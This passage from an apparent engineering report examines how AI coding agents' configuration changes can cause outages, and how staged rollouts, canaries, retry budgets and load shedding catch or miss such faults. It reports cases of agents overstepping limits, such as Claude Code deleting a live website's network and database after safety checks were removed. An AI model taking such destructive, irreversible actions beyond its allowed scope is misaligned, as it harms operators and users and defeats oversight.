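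The freeze happened because the program waited before each new attempt, so a longer backoff would have made it worse. The waits also meant that the program added little traffic to Slack, so this was not a case of retry amplification. At one request per second, the job needs at least ten minutes to get through 600 old conversations even if nothing goes wrong, and a correct kind of wait would not have shortened that.

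Doubrovkine solved the problem by moving the job into a task that runs every 30 minutes, behind a setting that is off by default. A separate script slowly worked through the thousands of conversations that existing customers had accumulated. GitHub Copilot then rewrote the job to close only a limited number of conversations at a time. The AI could evidently write suitable code once a person had recognized that the whole application shared one limit. Doubrovkine doesn't say how long the problem lasted or how many users it affected, and it isn't clear from the post whether the version that froze ever ran for customers.

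In a third case, the agent had direct access to the live system. Nolan (2026) reports in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* that the engineer Alexey Grigorev was updating a website with Claude Code when it began to destroy the site's live network, services and database, which held years of course data. Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation did not correctly distinguish real resources from those that were safe to delete. This is consistent with a tool losing its record of the existing infrastructure. Keeping that record in a shared place would reduce the risk, and the lack of a shared record was the most common smell that Barrak and colleagues found in agents' infrastructure changes.

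Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS and later wrote that letting the agent handle the changes from start to finish had removed the safety checks. A preview of the planned changes would probably have prevented the data loss if someone had read it.

### The claim about rushed patches in November 2026

In the week after the Microsoft 365 outage of November 12, systems also failed at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), several banks, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA). *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Washington Sun report that cites three people familiar with private talks. They said that Wall Street executives and the NSA had blamed the failures on hurried fixes to security flaws that AI models had found, and that the fixes had temporarily overwhelmed the systems.

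In this claim, unlike in the other cases, AI's role is to find the flaws, and because attackers have similar tools, organizations install fixes before they can test them properly. The claim doesn't require an AI to have written or installed any of the fixes, and the reports don't establish who did.

Microsoft's monthly update in October fixed about 1,400 security flaws, up from about 170 a year earlier. Bank of America assigned 3,000 of its own staff and hired 1,000 contractors to fix flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed, according to *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026).

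If each fix had a one in 10,000 chance of breaking something important at a given company, the chance of at least one such failure would be about 1.7% with 170 fixes and about 13% with 1,400. The real effect could be smaller, because Microsoft bundles its fixes and a company can test the bundle as a whole. It could also be larger if the extra work leaves less time for each test.

Some officials support the explanation. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner linked botched patches to the NSA outage and the bank outages. In IANS's *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far* (2026), Warner himself suggests only that such work could be straining networks. Deutscher's *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed the disruptions to patching "on much larger scale". These statements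 may not be independent, since Warner, Clayton and the newspaper's sources could all be relying on what the same banks and agencies told them.

There is less evidence about individual outages. Hochstein's list of nine outages from that week, *Incidents in the news* (Surfing Complexity), includes only one that was explicitly reported to involve patching. The NSA's outage followed a patch for vulnerabilities in the programming language PHP that had become known the month before. JPMorgan Chase's problem reportedly involved a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update. Either could have been a security fix, but neither was reported as one. At the software company Workday, services at a backup site wrote to the live databases by mistake. Hochstein found no details of how the systems at Anthropic, United Airlines and Marriott had failed.

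The FAA outage, which led to more than 12,000 flight cancellations, seems to have had another cause. About 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds saturated the FAA's network. The first hypothesis was that a new router in Arkansas had triggered them, but Hanna and Muldowney report in *Why is Everything Breaking?* that officials finally blamed a newly installed fiber-optic cable. The saturation looks more like the overloads in the earlier models than like anything reported about the NSA's network, and nobody has linked the outage to a flaw that AI found.

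The patching claim is well supported for one outage, plausible for the banks and doubtful as an explanation of the whole week. Even where it holds, waiting longer to patch carries its own risk. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that staff don't always have time to test every update because attackers can exploit known vulnerabilities. He compared the outages to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is disruptive but better than a collapse.

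### Why a matching case may be missing

No case has five yeses, possibly because such outages are rare. Most of the agents' changes may be harmless, or retry limits and other protections may stop the harmful ones from causing a collapse.

Gaps in reporting could produce the same result. If an outage of this kind has happened, and each of the five facts had an independent 50% chance of appearing in a public account, the chance of all five appearing would be 0.5⁵, or about 3%. Authorship is perhaps the least likely to appear, since many changes made by agents are recorded under a person's name.

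Agents have also only recently begun making changes on a large scale. The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Rollback Is the Product*, cites a statement by the head of Vercel, a company that hosts websites, that coding agents triggered more than half of its roughly six million daily deployments in June 2026, compared with under 3% six months earlier. The figure includes previews that never reach the public. A dangerous setting can do no harm for months until some event triggers it, as happened with the defect behind the Microsoft 365 outage, so many of the settings that agents changed in the second half of 2026 may not have been through such an event yet.

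The lack of a publicly documented case is therefore only weak evidence that agents' configuration changes are safe. Claims that such a change has already caused a major cascading outage also go beyond the public record.

### Weak process or added risk

In its reply about Cost Explorer, Amazon said that the agent exposed a weakness that any tool or person could have exposed. The same explanation could apply to all these cases, and much of the evidence fits it. The role's permissions were too broad, Grigorev had removed the safety checks, and the largest retail outage involved an operator who bypassed the approval process, apparently without any AI.

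Conventional automation has failed in similar ways. In October 2025, as paddo recounts, one copy of an AWS program for managing internet addresses applied an outdated plan, and another copy of the program then deleted the record that had just gone live. A major AWS database service was down for nearly three hours, and the effects on other services lasted about fourteen hours.

Operators need to know how often a mistake that "could happen with any tool" will happen, and an agent can make it more often than an engineer because it performs more operations. Suppose that a role allows its user to delete a live environment, and that one in 10,000 operations is a mistaken deletion, whoever performs it. An engineer who performs 20 operations on each of 250 working days a year makes this mistake about once every two years. An agent that performs 400 on each of those days makes it about ten times a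 year. Amazon warned internally that AI would expose existing gaps in the control plane faster.

Agents can also weaken the process that is supposed to contain them. An anonymous Amazon engineer told Nolan that people rely on AI so much that they "stop reviewing the code altogether". This is one person's opinion, but it is consistent with Faros AI data, cited by paddo, that show a 31.3% rise in the number of changes merged without any review. If using agents leads people to check less, a company can't treat its weak process as a separate problem that predates them.

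It is harder to tell whether a lack of context makes agents' individual changes worse than people's. In the Slack fix, the shared limit wasn't visible in the lines the AI was editing. David Loker of CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, described a similar near miss to Nolan. An assistant had written valid-looking code based on faulty assumptions about the underlying system, and it would have taken down the company's database. People lack context too, and the outdated wiki at Amazon could have misled an engineer who read it directly. But that engineer would have had a chance to notice the page's age, while someone who receives only the AI's conclusion may not.

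One way to separate the two readings is to ask whether a better process would have prevented the outage with the same agent. It probably would have for Cost Explorer and the course website, where narrower permissions or a person reading the plan could have stopped the deletion. This is less clear for the Slack application, because a reviewer would have needed to know both Slack's limit and how the library handled waiting.

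The view that agents only expose weak processes is hardest to defend for the retry change, because that change can reach the live service even when everyone follows every step.

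## Staged rollout and runtime limits: what they catch and what they miss

Operators can still limit the damage from a harmful change after it has merged. They can use a staged rollout, which applies the change to a small part of the system first and then expands it in steps. They can also set runtime limits, such as a cap on retries, which restrain an overload regardless of the service's other settings. An ordinary staged rollout would probably not reveal the problem with the retry change, but a 10% cap on retries would prevent the collapse.

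### From a few servers to every region

The canary is the first part of the system to receive a change. Google's *Canarying Releases* recommends using one because test environments never match production exactly, so some defects appear only under real traffic. Releasing a change everywhere at once exposes the whole system to those defects.

*Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* (Tang et al., 2015) describes Facebook's procedure for staged rollouts. Each configuration had a specification that set the phases of the trial, the servers in each phase, the metrics to watch and the results that counted as a pass. In the paper's example, the new values went to 20 servers first and then to a cluster of thousands. A tool compared metrics such as click-through rate on these servers and on others that still had the old values. Time of day and news events affect both groups, so a difference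 between them probably comes from the change.

The trial took about ten minutes. If the servers became unhealthy, the tool restored the old values automatically. Otherwise, the new values reached hundreds of thousands of servers about 15 seconds later.

Microsoft's cloud, Azure, widens its rollouts more slowly. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) lists three test environments, then a region with little traffic, a busier region, half of the paired regions and the other half. More than a fifth of the rollouts took over 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours. At Cloudflare, the team that owns a service decides how long to wait between steps and how many errors to tolerate.

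### The retry change at 1%, 10% and 25%

Suppose that operators give the new setting of four attempts to a share f of the clients, and that these clients send the same share of the traffic. If the backend stalls for long enough, every attempt times out. The changed clients then send four attempts per request and the others send one, so the load is

600 × (1 + 3f)

requests per second. The table also shows what happens to a long backlog once the backend is running again at 1,000 requests per second.

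| Share of clients changed | Load on a normal day | Load during a full stall | Backlog after the stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 600 | 600 | Shrinks by 400 per second |
| 1% | 600.1 | 618 | Shrinks by 382 per second |
| 10% | 600.6 | 780 | Shrinks by 220 per second |
| 25% | 601.5 | 1,050 | Grows by 50 per second |
| 100% | 606 | 2,400 | Grows by 1,400 per second |

The load during a stall exceeds 1,000 only if f is above about 22%. Below that, the backend always recovers, so a canary of 1% or 10% looks healthy even if the backend freezes during the trial. At 25%, the two-second freeze from the earlier example keeps the backend overloaded. Its queue shrinks to about 1,250 requests, which is still too long for anyone to get an answer within one second, and then grows again.

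Even a full rollout looks healthy until something stalls. If stalls long enough to expose the problem happen once every 30 days on average, a ten-minute trial has about a 1 in 4,300 chance of including one. Extending the trial to a day raises the chance to about 3%.

The comparison with unchanged machines makes the change look even better, because the canary shows fewer errors on a normal day. During a stall, requests from both groups wait in the same queue, but the canary's clients get three more tries. The comparison can detect only harm that affects the canary more than the other machines, but here the harm falls on a backend both groups share.

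A canary that reaches 1% of users can also harm far more than 1% of them. *Fail at Scale*, Facebook engineer Maurer's account of common failures, gives an example in which 1% of requests call an experimental service that normally answers in a millisecond. If the service slows to a full second, those requests can occupy so many threads (the workers that process requests) that the other 99% can't run. Suppose a server handles 1,000 requests per second and each occupies a thread for ten milliseconds, so about ten threads are busy at any moment. The slow calls occupy about ten more, and a server with 16 threads runs out. Comparing the 1% of users with everyone else could miss much of this, because both groups suffer. Facebook therefore also tried each change on a small set of servers, where a crash or a shortage of memory would stand out.

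### Exposing the fault during the rollout

Operators can find the problem with the retry change by stalling the backend at each rollout stage and measuring how long recovery takes. Suppose each stall lasts ten seconds. Before the change, new requests start getting timely answers again 12.5 seconds after the stall ends. With 1% of clients changed, this takes about 13.5 seconds, a difference that normal variation could hide. With 10% changed, it takes 29 seconds.

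The slower recovery gives operators a warning before any collapse. If the backlog shrank by 400 per second before the change and shrinks by 220 per second with 10% of clients changed, a straight line through these two points reaches zero at about 22% of clients, so operators can stop the rollout at 10%.

The time of day matters as much as the size of the stage. If traffic falls to 200 requests per second at night, even a full rollout produces at most 800 attempts per second, and the backend passes every stall test. At a daytime peak of 800 requests per second, overload can sustain itself once about 8% of clients have the new setting. A rollout should therefore include a test at peak traffic before it goes beyond a few percent of clients.

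The location of the canary matters too. Suppose a company has 20 equal regions, each with its own backend. If it gives the new setting to 5% of clients in every region, each backend still recovers from a stall. Giving the setting to all the clients in one region changes the same number of clients, but that region's load can rise from 30 requests per second to 120, and its backend can handle only 50, so a stall there reveals the full problem. This works only if the regions are separate, because callers in the canary region that use another region's backend put that region at risk too.

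A deliberate stall harms real users. Even with the old setting, freezing the whole backend for ten seconds would cause about 13,500 errors, while freezing it in just one of the 20 regions would cause about 675. Operators should run the test only where they can quickly send users elsewhere. During the test, they should watch the backend as well as the canary, especially how long requests wait, how many attempts each user request produces, and how much work the backend finishes after the client has given up.

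### What canaries have caught

The best public example of a canary that caught a serving-configuration change comes from Meta's *Limiting the Blast Radius*. Meta has more than 20 data center regions and can lose one without users noticing. As the last step before a worldwide release, it applies a new configuration to one randomly chosen region for about ten minutes. In one case, an engineer set a timeout too low, which broke logins in that region, and the system blocked the change from going further. Meta reports at least half a dozen such cases in about two years.

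The low timeout did harm on a normal day, so ten minutes of ordinary traffic exposed it. Testing a whole region is also close to what it would take to expose the retry change, but Meta doesn't mention deliberately causing a stall, and without one the retry change would almost certainly pass.

*Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* (2016), a blog review with the same title as the original paper on Facebook's earlier system, questions whether canaries would catch slow problems such as memory leaks, or a change that harmed other applications or backend services. Continuous Delivery 2.0's *Facebook Configuration Management (Six)*, a summary of the Facebook work, reports that 16% of high-impact incidents over three months were related to configuration management. It puts load-related problems in a separate category because they are hard to predict.

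Microsoft's Gandalf, which monitors rollouts across Azure, was built to detect subtler faults. Azure had more than 300 rollouts a day, so the program also has to identify which one caused a fault. A fault on a machine counts as a vote against every component updated there beforehand, while faults that appeared before an update count in that update's favor. Votes from the first hour after an update have a weight of 8, and later ones have weights of 4, 2 and 1. The program also rules out an update if too few of the machines with the fault received it.

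Over eight months in 2018, this system caught 155 critical failures. It stopped 99.2% of suspicious rollouts before they reached production, and 92.4% of its alarms for one main group of components were correct. It also found faults that a ten-minute trial would have missed, including a network update that crashed machines between 24 and 72 hours after installation.

This is strong evidence that staged rollouts catch faults that appear on the updated machines within a few days. The retry change would be much harder to catch because the new setting goes to the callers, while the queue builds up on the backend. After several weeks, the change would also carry little weight in the vote. Li and colleagues describe a similar mistake. A faulty update deleted a folder without any immediate effect. When a customer's later update used that folder, Gandalf attributed the failure to the later update.

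Microsoft also reports that none of these rollouts caused a high-impact outage, which it counts as catching 100% of the serious faults. But this figure includes only outages that engineers traced to a rollout, and they might not trace an outage caused by the retry change back to its rollout.

A correct alarm doesn't help if people ignore it. When Gandalf linked failures in one Azure component to an update of another, the update's team insisted that the two were unrelated, and the release manager bypassed the block. The team found its error only after a second alarm at the next stage. According to Continuous Delivery 2.0, a Facebook engineer ignored a canary's rejection and caused crashes.

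### Why undoing the change may not end the overload

In the retry example, setting the number of attempts back to one would end the overload only after most clients had received the old value. The backlog starts to shrink when fewer than 22% of clients still make four attempts. If operators undid the change in steps of 10%, the backlog would keep growing until the eighth step. Operators therefore need a way to reverse a change faster than they rolled it out.

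In other cases, even a complete and instant reversal doesn't end the overload. Suppose clients have for years tried each failing request up to four times, and an agent's pull request removes half of the backend's servers. Capacity drops from 1,000 requests per second to 500, below the normal traffic of 600, and the backend becomes overloaded. Operators restore the servers, but by then retries have raised traffic to 2,400 attempts per second, more than the restored capacity of 1,000. The old configuration was already vulnerable, so returning to it doesn't remove the retries that sustain the overload.

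Restarting the backend to empty its queue may not work either. Clients whose requests were lost time out within a second and retry, so 2,400 attempts arrive in the first second after the restart. The new queue reaches 1,000 requests after 0.7 seconds. Requests that arrive later wait too long and time out, and the overload returns.

Operators have to reduce the load first. If they admit only 200 user requests per second, those requests can produce at most 800 attempts per second, and the backlog shrinks by at least 200 per second. They can raise the limit again once the queue is short. They may not have to cut traffic this far, since the simulated server that Alvaro and colleagues studied recovered at loads well above the level at which recovery is guaranteed, but operators shouldn't count on that during an outage.

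Operators don't need to reduce user traffic if they can tell clients to stop retrying. *Dealing with Metastability*, a university lecture, also lists extra capacity as a cure, but the backend in the retry example would need more than double its current capacity.

After servers crash, a single server that returns to full traffic will crash again, as in the example with five pools. Operators can instead start several servers with traffic blocked, admit a little traffic, check that the queue stays short, and then admit more.

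### How a retry budget alters the example

Reducing load by hand takes time, and the queue grows in the meantime. A retry budget reduces load automatically by letting clients retry only in proportion to their normal traffic. A 10% budget allows one retry for every ten first attempts, which limits the load in the earlier example to 660 attempts per second.

| | One attempt | Four attempts, no budget | Four attempts, 10% budget |
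|---|---|---|---|
| Visible errors on a normal day | 6 per second | One in 46 hours | One in 46 hours |
| Load during a full stall | 600 | 2,400 | 660 |
| Queue empty after a two-second freeze | In 3 seconds | Never | In under 4 seconds |
| Queue empty after a one-minute freeze | In 90 seconds | Never | In about 2 minutes |

On a normal day, when 1% of attempts fail, clients need about six retries per second, and the budget allows 60. The budget starts to block retries when about 9% of attempts fail. Above that rate, more users see errors, but the backend can still recover. With the budget, the agent's change would keep nearly all its benefit on normal days without making the service vulnerable.

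Budgets help even more when several layers retry. With a 10% budget at every layer, three layers multiply traffic by at most 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1, or about 1.33, instead of 64. The database in the earlier example would then be safe at up to about 750 user requests per second instead of 16.

A retry budget doesn't prevent every overload. Some designs might guarantee each client a minimum number of retries so that quiet clients can still retry. If 600 clients each send one request per second and may always add one retry, the load can double to 1,200 requests per second. If half of the backend's servers crash, leaving capacity for 500 requests per second, it can't handle even the first attempts. An agent can also change the budget. Raising it from 10% to 100% would allow 1,200 attempts per second, and the edit would pass the same checks as the original retry change.

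### Other limits while the service is running

Load shedding protects the backend even if clients misbehave. Deciding when to refuse a request is difficult, because a short queue is useful during a brief surge but a long one wastes work. Facebook's method, as Maurer described it in 2015, lets a new request wait up to 100 milliseconds if the queue was empty at some point in the last 100 milliseconds, and only 5 milliseconds otherwise. The backend in the example completes about five requests in that time, so thousands of stale requests could never build up.

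Facebook's servers also switched to answering the newest requests first when a queue formed, because the clients that sent them were the most likely to still be waiting. This has much the same effect as the separate queue for first attempts that Farahbakhsh and colleagues proposed, but the server doesn't need to recognize retries.

Clients can also limit their own requests. Facebook capped the number of unanswered requests each client could have with a service. Suppose the backend normally answers in 50 milliseconds and clients send 600 requests per second. About 30 requests are then unanswered at any moment, well below a combined cap of 300. During a stall, each request would stay unanswered for one second until it timed out, so the cap would limit the clients to about 300 requests per second.

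A circuit breaker stops calls to a failing service for a while, then sends a few trial requests to see whether it has recovered. If all the callers stopped for 30 seconds, the backend could clear a backlog of 6,800 requests in about seven seconds, but users would get immediate errors for the full 30 seconds. A breaker that opens at too low an error rate can also make a small fault worse. If one of ten servers fails and the breaker opens at a 5% error rate, callers lose access to the nine working servers as well.

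Randomized delays keep clients from retrying at the same time. If 1,200 clients lose their connections together and each waits exactly one second, they all come back at once. If each picks a random delay of up to ten seconds, they add about 120 requests per second to the normal 600, a total the backend can handle. But like backoff, random delays don't lower the worst-case load during a long stall.

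Keeping the last working configuration helps when a program can't read its new settings. The program continues with the old ones and alerts an operator. Tang and colleagues reported that Facebook's servers also kept a copy on disk, so applications could start even if the whole configuration system was down. Falling back to the old settings would have prevented Cloudflare's November 2025 crash on an oversized file, but it wouldn't help with a retry count of four, because the program can read that value.

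Cached data can also delay the signs of a failure. In December 2024, according to an OpenAI postmortem quoted by Willison, a new monitoring service made every machine in a cluster run operations that took more work the larger the cluster was. With ten times as many machines, the total load would be 100 times as high, so a test on a small cluster could look fine. The load overwhelmed the systems that manage the clusters. Services kept finding one another through cached addresses until these expired over the next 20 minutes, so a ten-minute trial might have ended before the services began to fail.

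Isaacs and colleagues, most of them at AWS, consider such protections effective against the vast majority of cloud failures, with metastable failures as the rare exceptions.

### What changed after the 2025 outages

Cloudflare was still extending staged rollout to configuration when it had another outage on December 5, 2025. Its engineers were gradually rolling out a higher memory limit to protect customers from a serious flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites (Cloudflare, 2025). When they noticed that an internal test tool didn't support the new limit, they turned the tool off through a configuration system that reached every server within about a minute.

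Turning off the tool exposed an old bug, and sites that account for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic returned errors for 25 minutes. Traffic recovered as soon as the servers received the old setting, because no backlog or retries kept the failure going.

By spring 2026, Cloudflare had built a system called Snapstone that releases configuration in steps, and teams decide which files or switches it covers. Its programs now keep their last working configuration where possible. Cloudflare has also split the service that runs customers' code into separate copies for different groups of customers, and it started more than 50 deployments of this service in one week.

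Cloudflare says this work would have prevented both 2025 outages. That is plausible, because both faults produced errors almost immediately and a small canary would have shown them. But the claim is still an engineering judgment, and Cloudflare doesn't report how many harmful changes Snapstone has stopped or whether configuration outages have become rarer.

Carrying out the reforms also created new risks. Tuber and Trumic (2026) explain in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* that Cloudflare wanted to replace a risky manual step with an automated one. The new program was supposed to find blocks of internet addresses that customers had asked to remove. A faulty query instead returned every customer-owned block, and the program began deleting them one by one.

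The program removed 1,100 of Cloudflare's 4,306 blocks, about a quarter, in 50 minutes. Removing them all at that rate would have taken more than three hours, so engineers had time to intervene. They stopped the program by hand at 18:46 UTC, but that didn't restore what it had deleted. Cloudflare had to send some customers' settings to every machine again, and the last blocks didn't return until 23:03. Tuber and Trumic announced a circuit breaker that would halt unusually fast or broad deletions. They also announced stored snapshots that would make it quicker to return to a working state.

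Google made similar promises in its incident report on the June 2025 outage. It committed to spreading globally copied data in steps, with time to detect problems, and to checking that its systems use randomized, growing delays between retries. There appears to be no public figure for how much of this Google has completed or how well it has worked.

*Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes a shared service at Google that evaluated hundreds of thousands of production changes a day, including changes to configuration and data. Even so, Google's faulty policy of 2025 reached every region within seconds. A staged rollout can limit the damage only from changes that go through it, and an agent or engineer may not know which ones do.

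### Delays, emergencies and too many changes

Staged rollout slows down every change. At Meta, more than 95% of configuration changes that go through both stages of testing finish in under 30 minutes. Meta doesn't expect to test every change this way, because some can't wait, such as changes to security settings, automatic scaling and routing weights.

Routing weights can cause a cascade, so exempting them from staged rollout leaves a serious gap. But if a pool of servers fails and the new weights take 20 minutes to arrive, the delay may cause an overload. An operator could allow fast changes within limits it has already tested. In the earlier example with five pools, capping each pool at 90% of its capacity would reject the edit that raised two of them to 105%.

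Security fixes pose the same problem. According to Willison, Cloudflare's July 2019 outage began with a firewall rule that skipped most of the normal rollout stages so that the company could respond quickly to new vulnerabilities. Even a short stage can help, and few emergencies are so urgent that five minutes matter. In Cloudflare's December 2025 outage, automated alerts had gone off by 08:50, three minutes after the change. Five minutes on 1% of the servers would probably have revealed those errors, though a stage that short would reveal nothing about the retry change.

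The number of changes is a harder problem. In 2024, Meta had more than 100,000 configuration changes a day, many of them from conventional automation, and raised the share that went through regional testing from about 5% to over 15%. If all 100,000 were spread evenly over the day and tested for ten minutes each, about 700 would be under test at any moment, or 35 in each of 20 regions. If a region then became unhealthy, operators would have dozens of possible causes to investigate.

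Changes tested at the same time can also interact. Suppose one team allows 10% of the clients that call a web server to make four attempts per request, while another allows the same for 10% of the web servers that call the backend. Each change alone raises the worst-case load from 600 to 780 requests per second, so each team would calculate that its own canary was safe. Together they raise it to 600 × 1.3 × 1.3 = 1,014, slightly more than the backend can handle.

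Testing one change at a time avoids this but limits the pace. If each change needs a shared backend to itself for two hours, the backend can handle 12 changes a day. A company with five such changes a day is well within that limit. If agents increase that number eightfold, as Anthropic reported for its code output, 40 changes arrive each day and the backlog grows by 28 a day.

To clear the queue, it is better to reserve the long trials with a stall for changes that push the worst-case load above capacity, as with load tests before the merge. The load calculation has to include the other changes under test, or it will miss combinations like the two retry settings above. Testing ten changes as a bundle would also clear the queue, but if each has a 1% chance of failing its trial, almost 10% of bundles will fail, and each failure will usually hold back nine harmless changes. Shortening the trials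 would let through more of the slow faults that Gandalf caught after a day or more.
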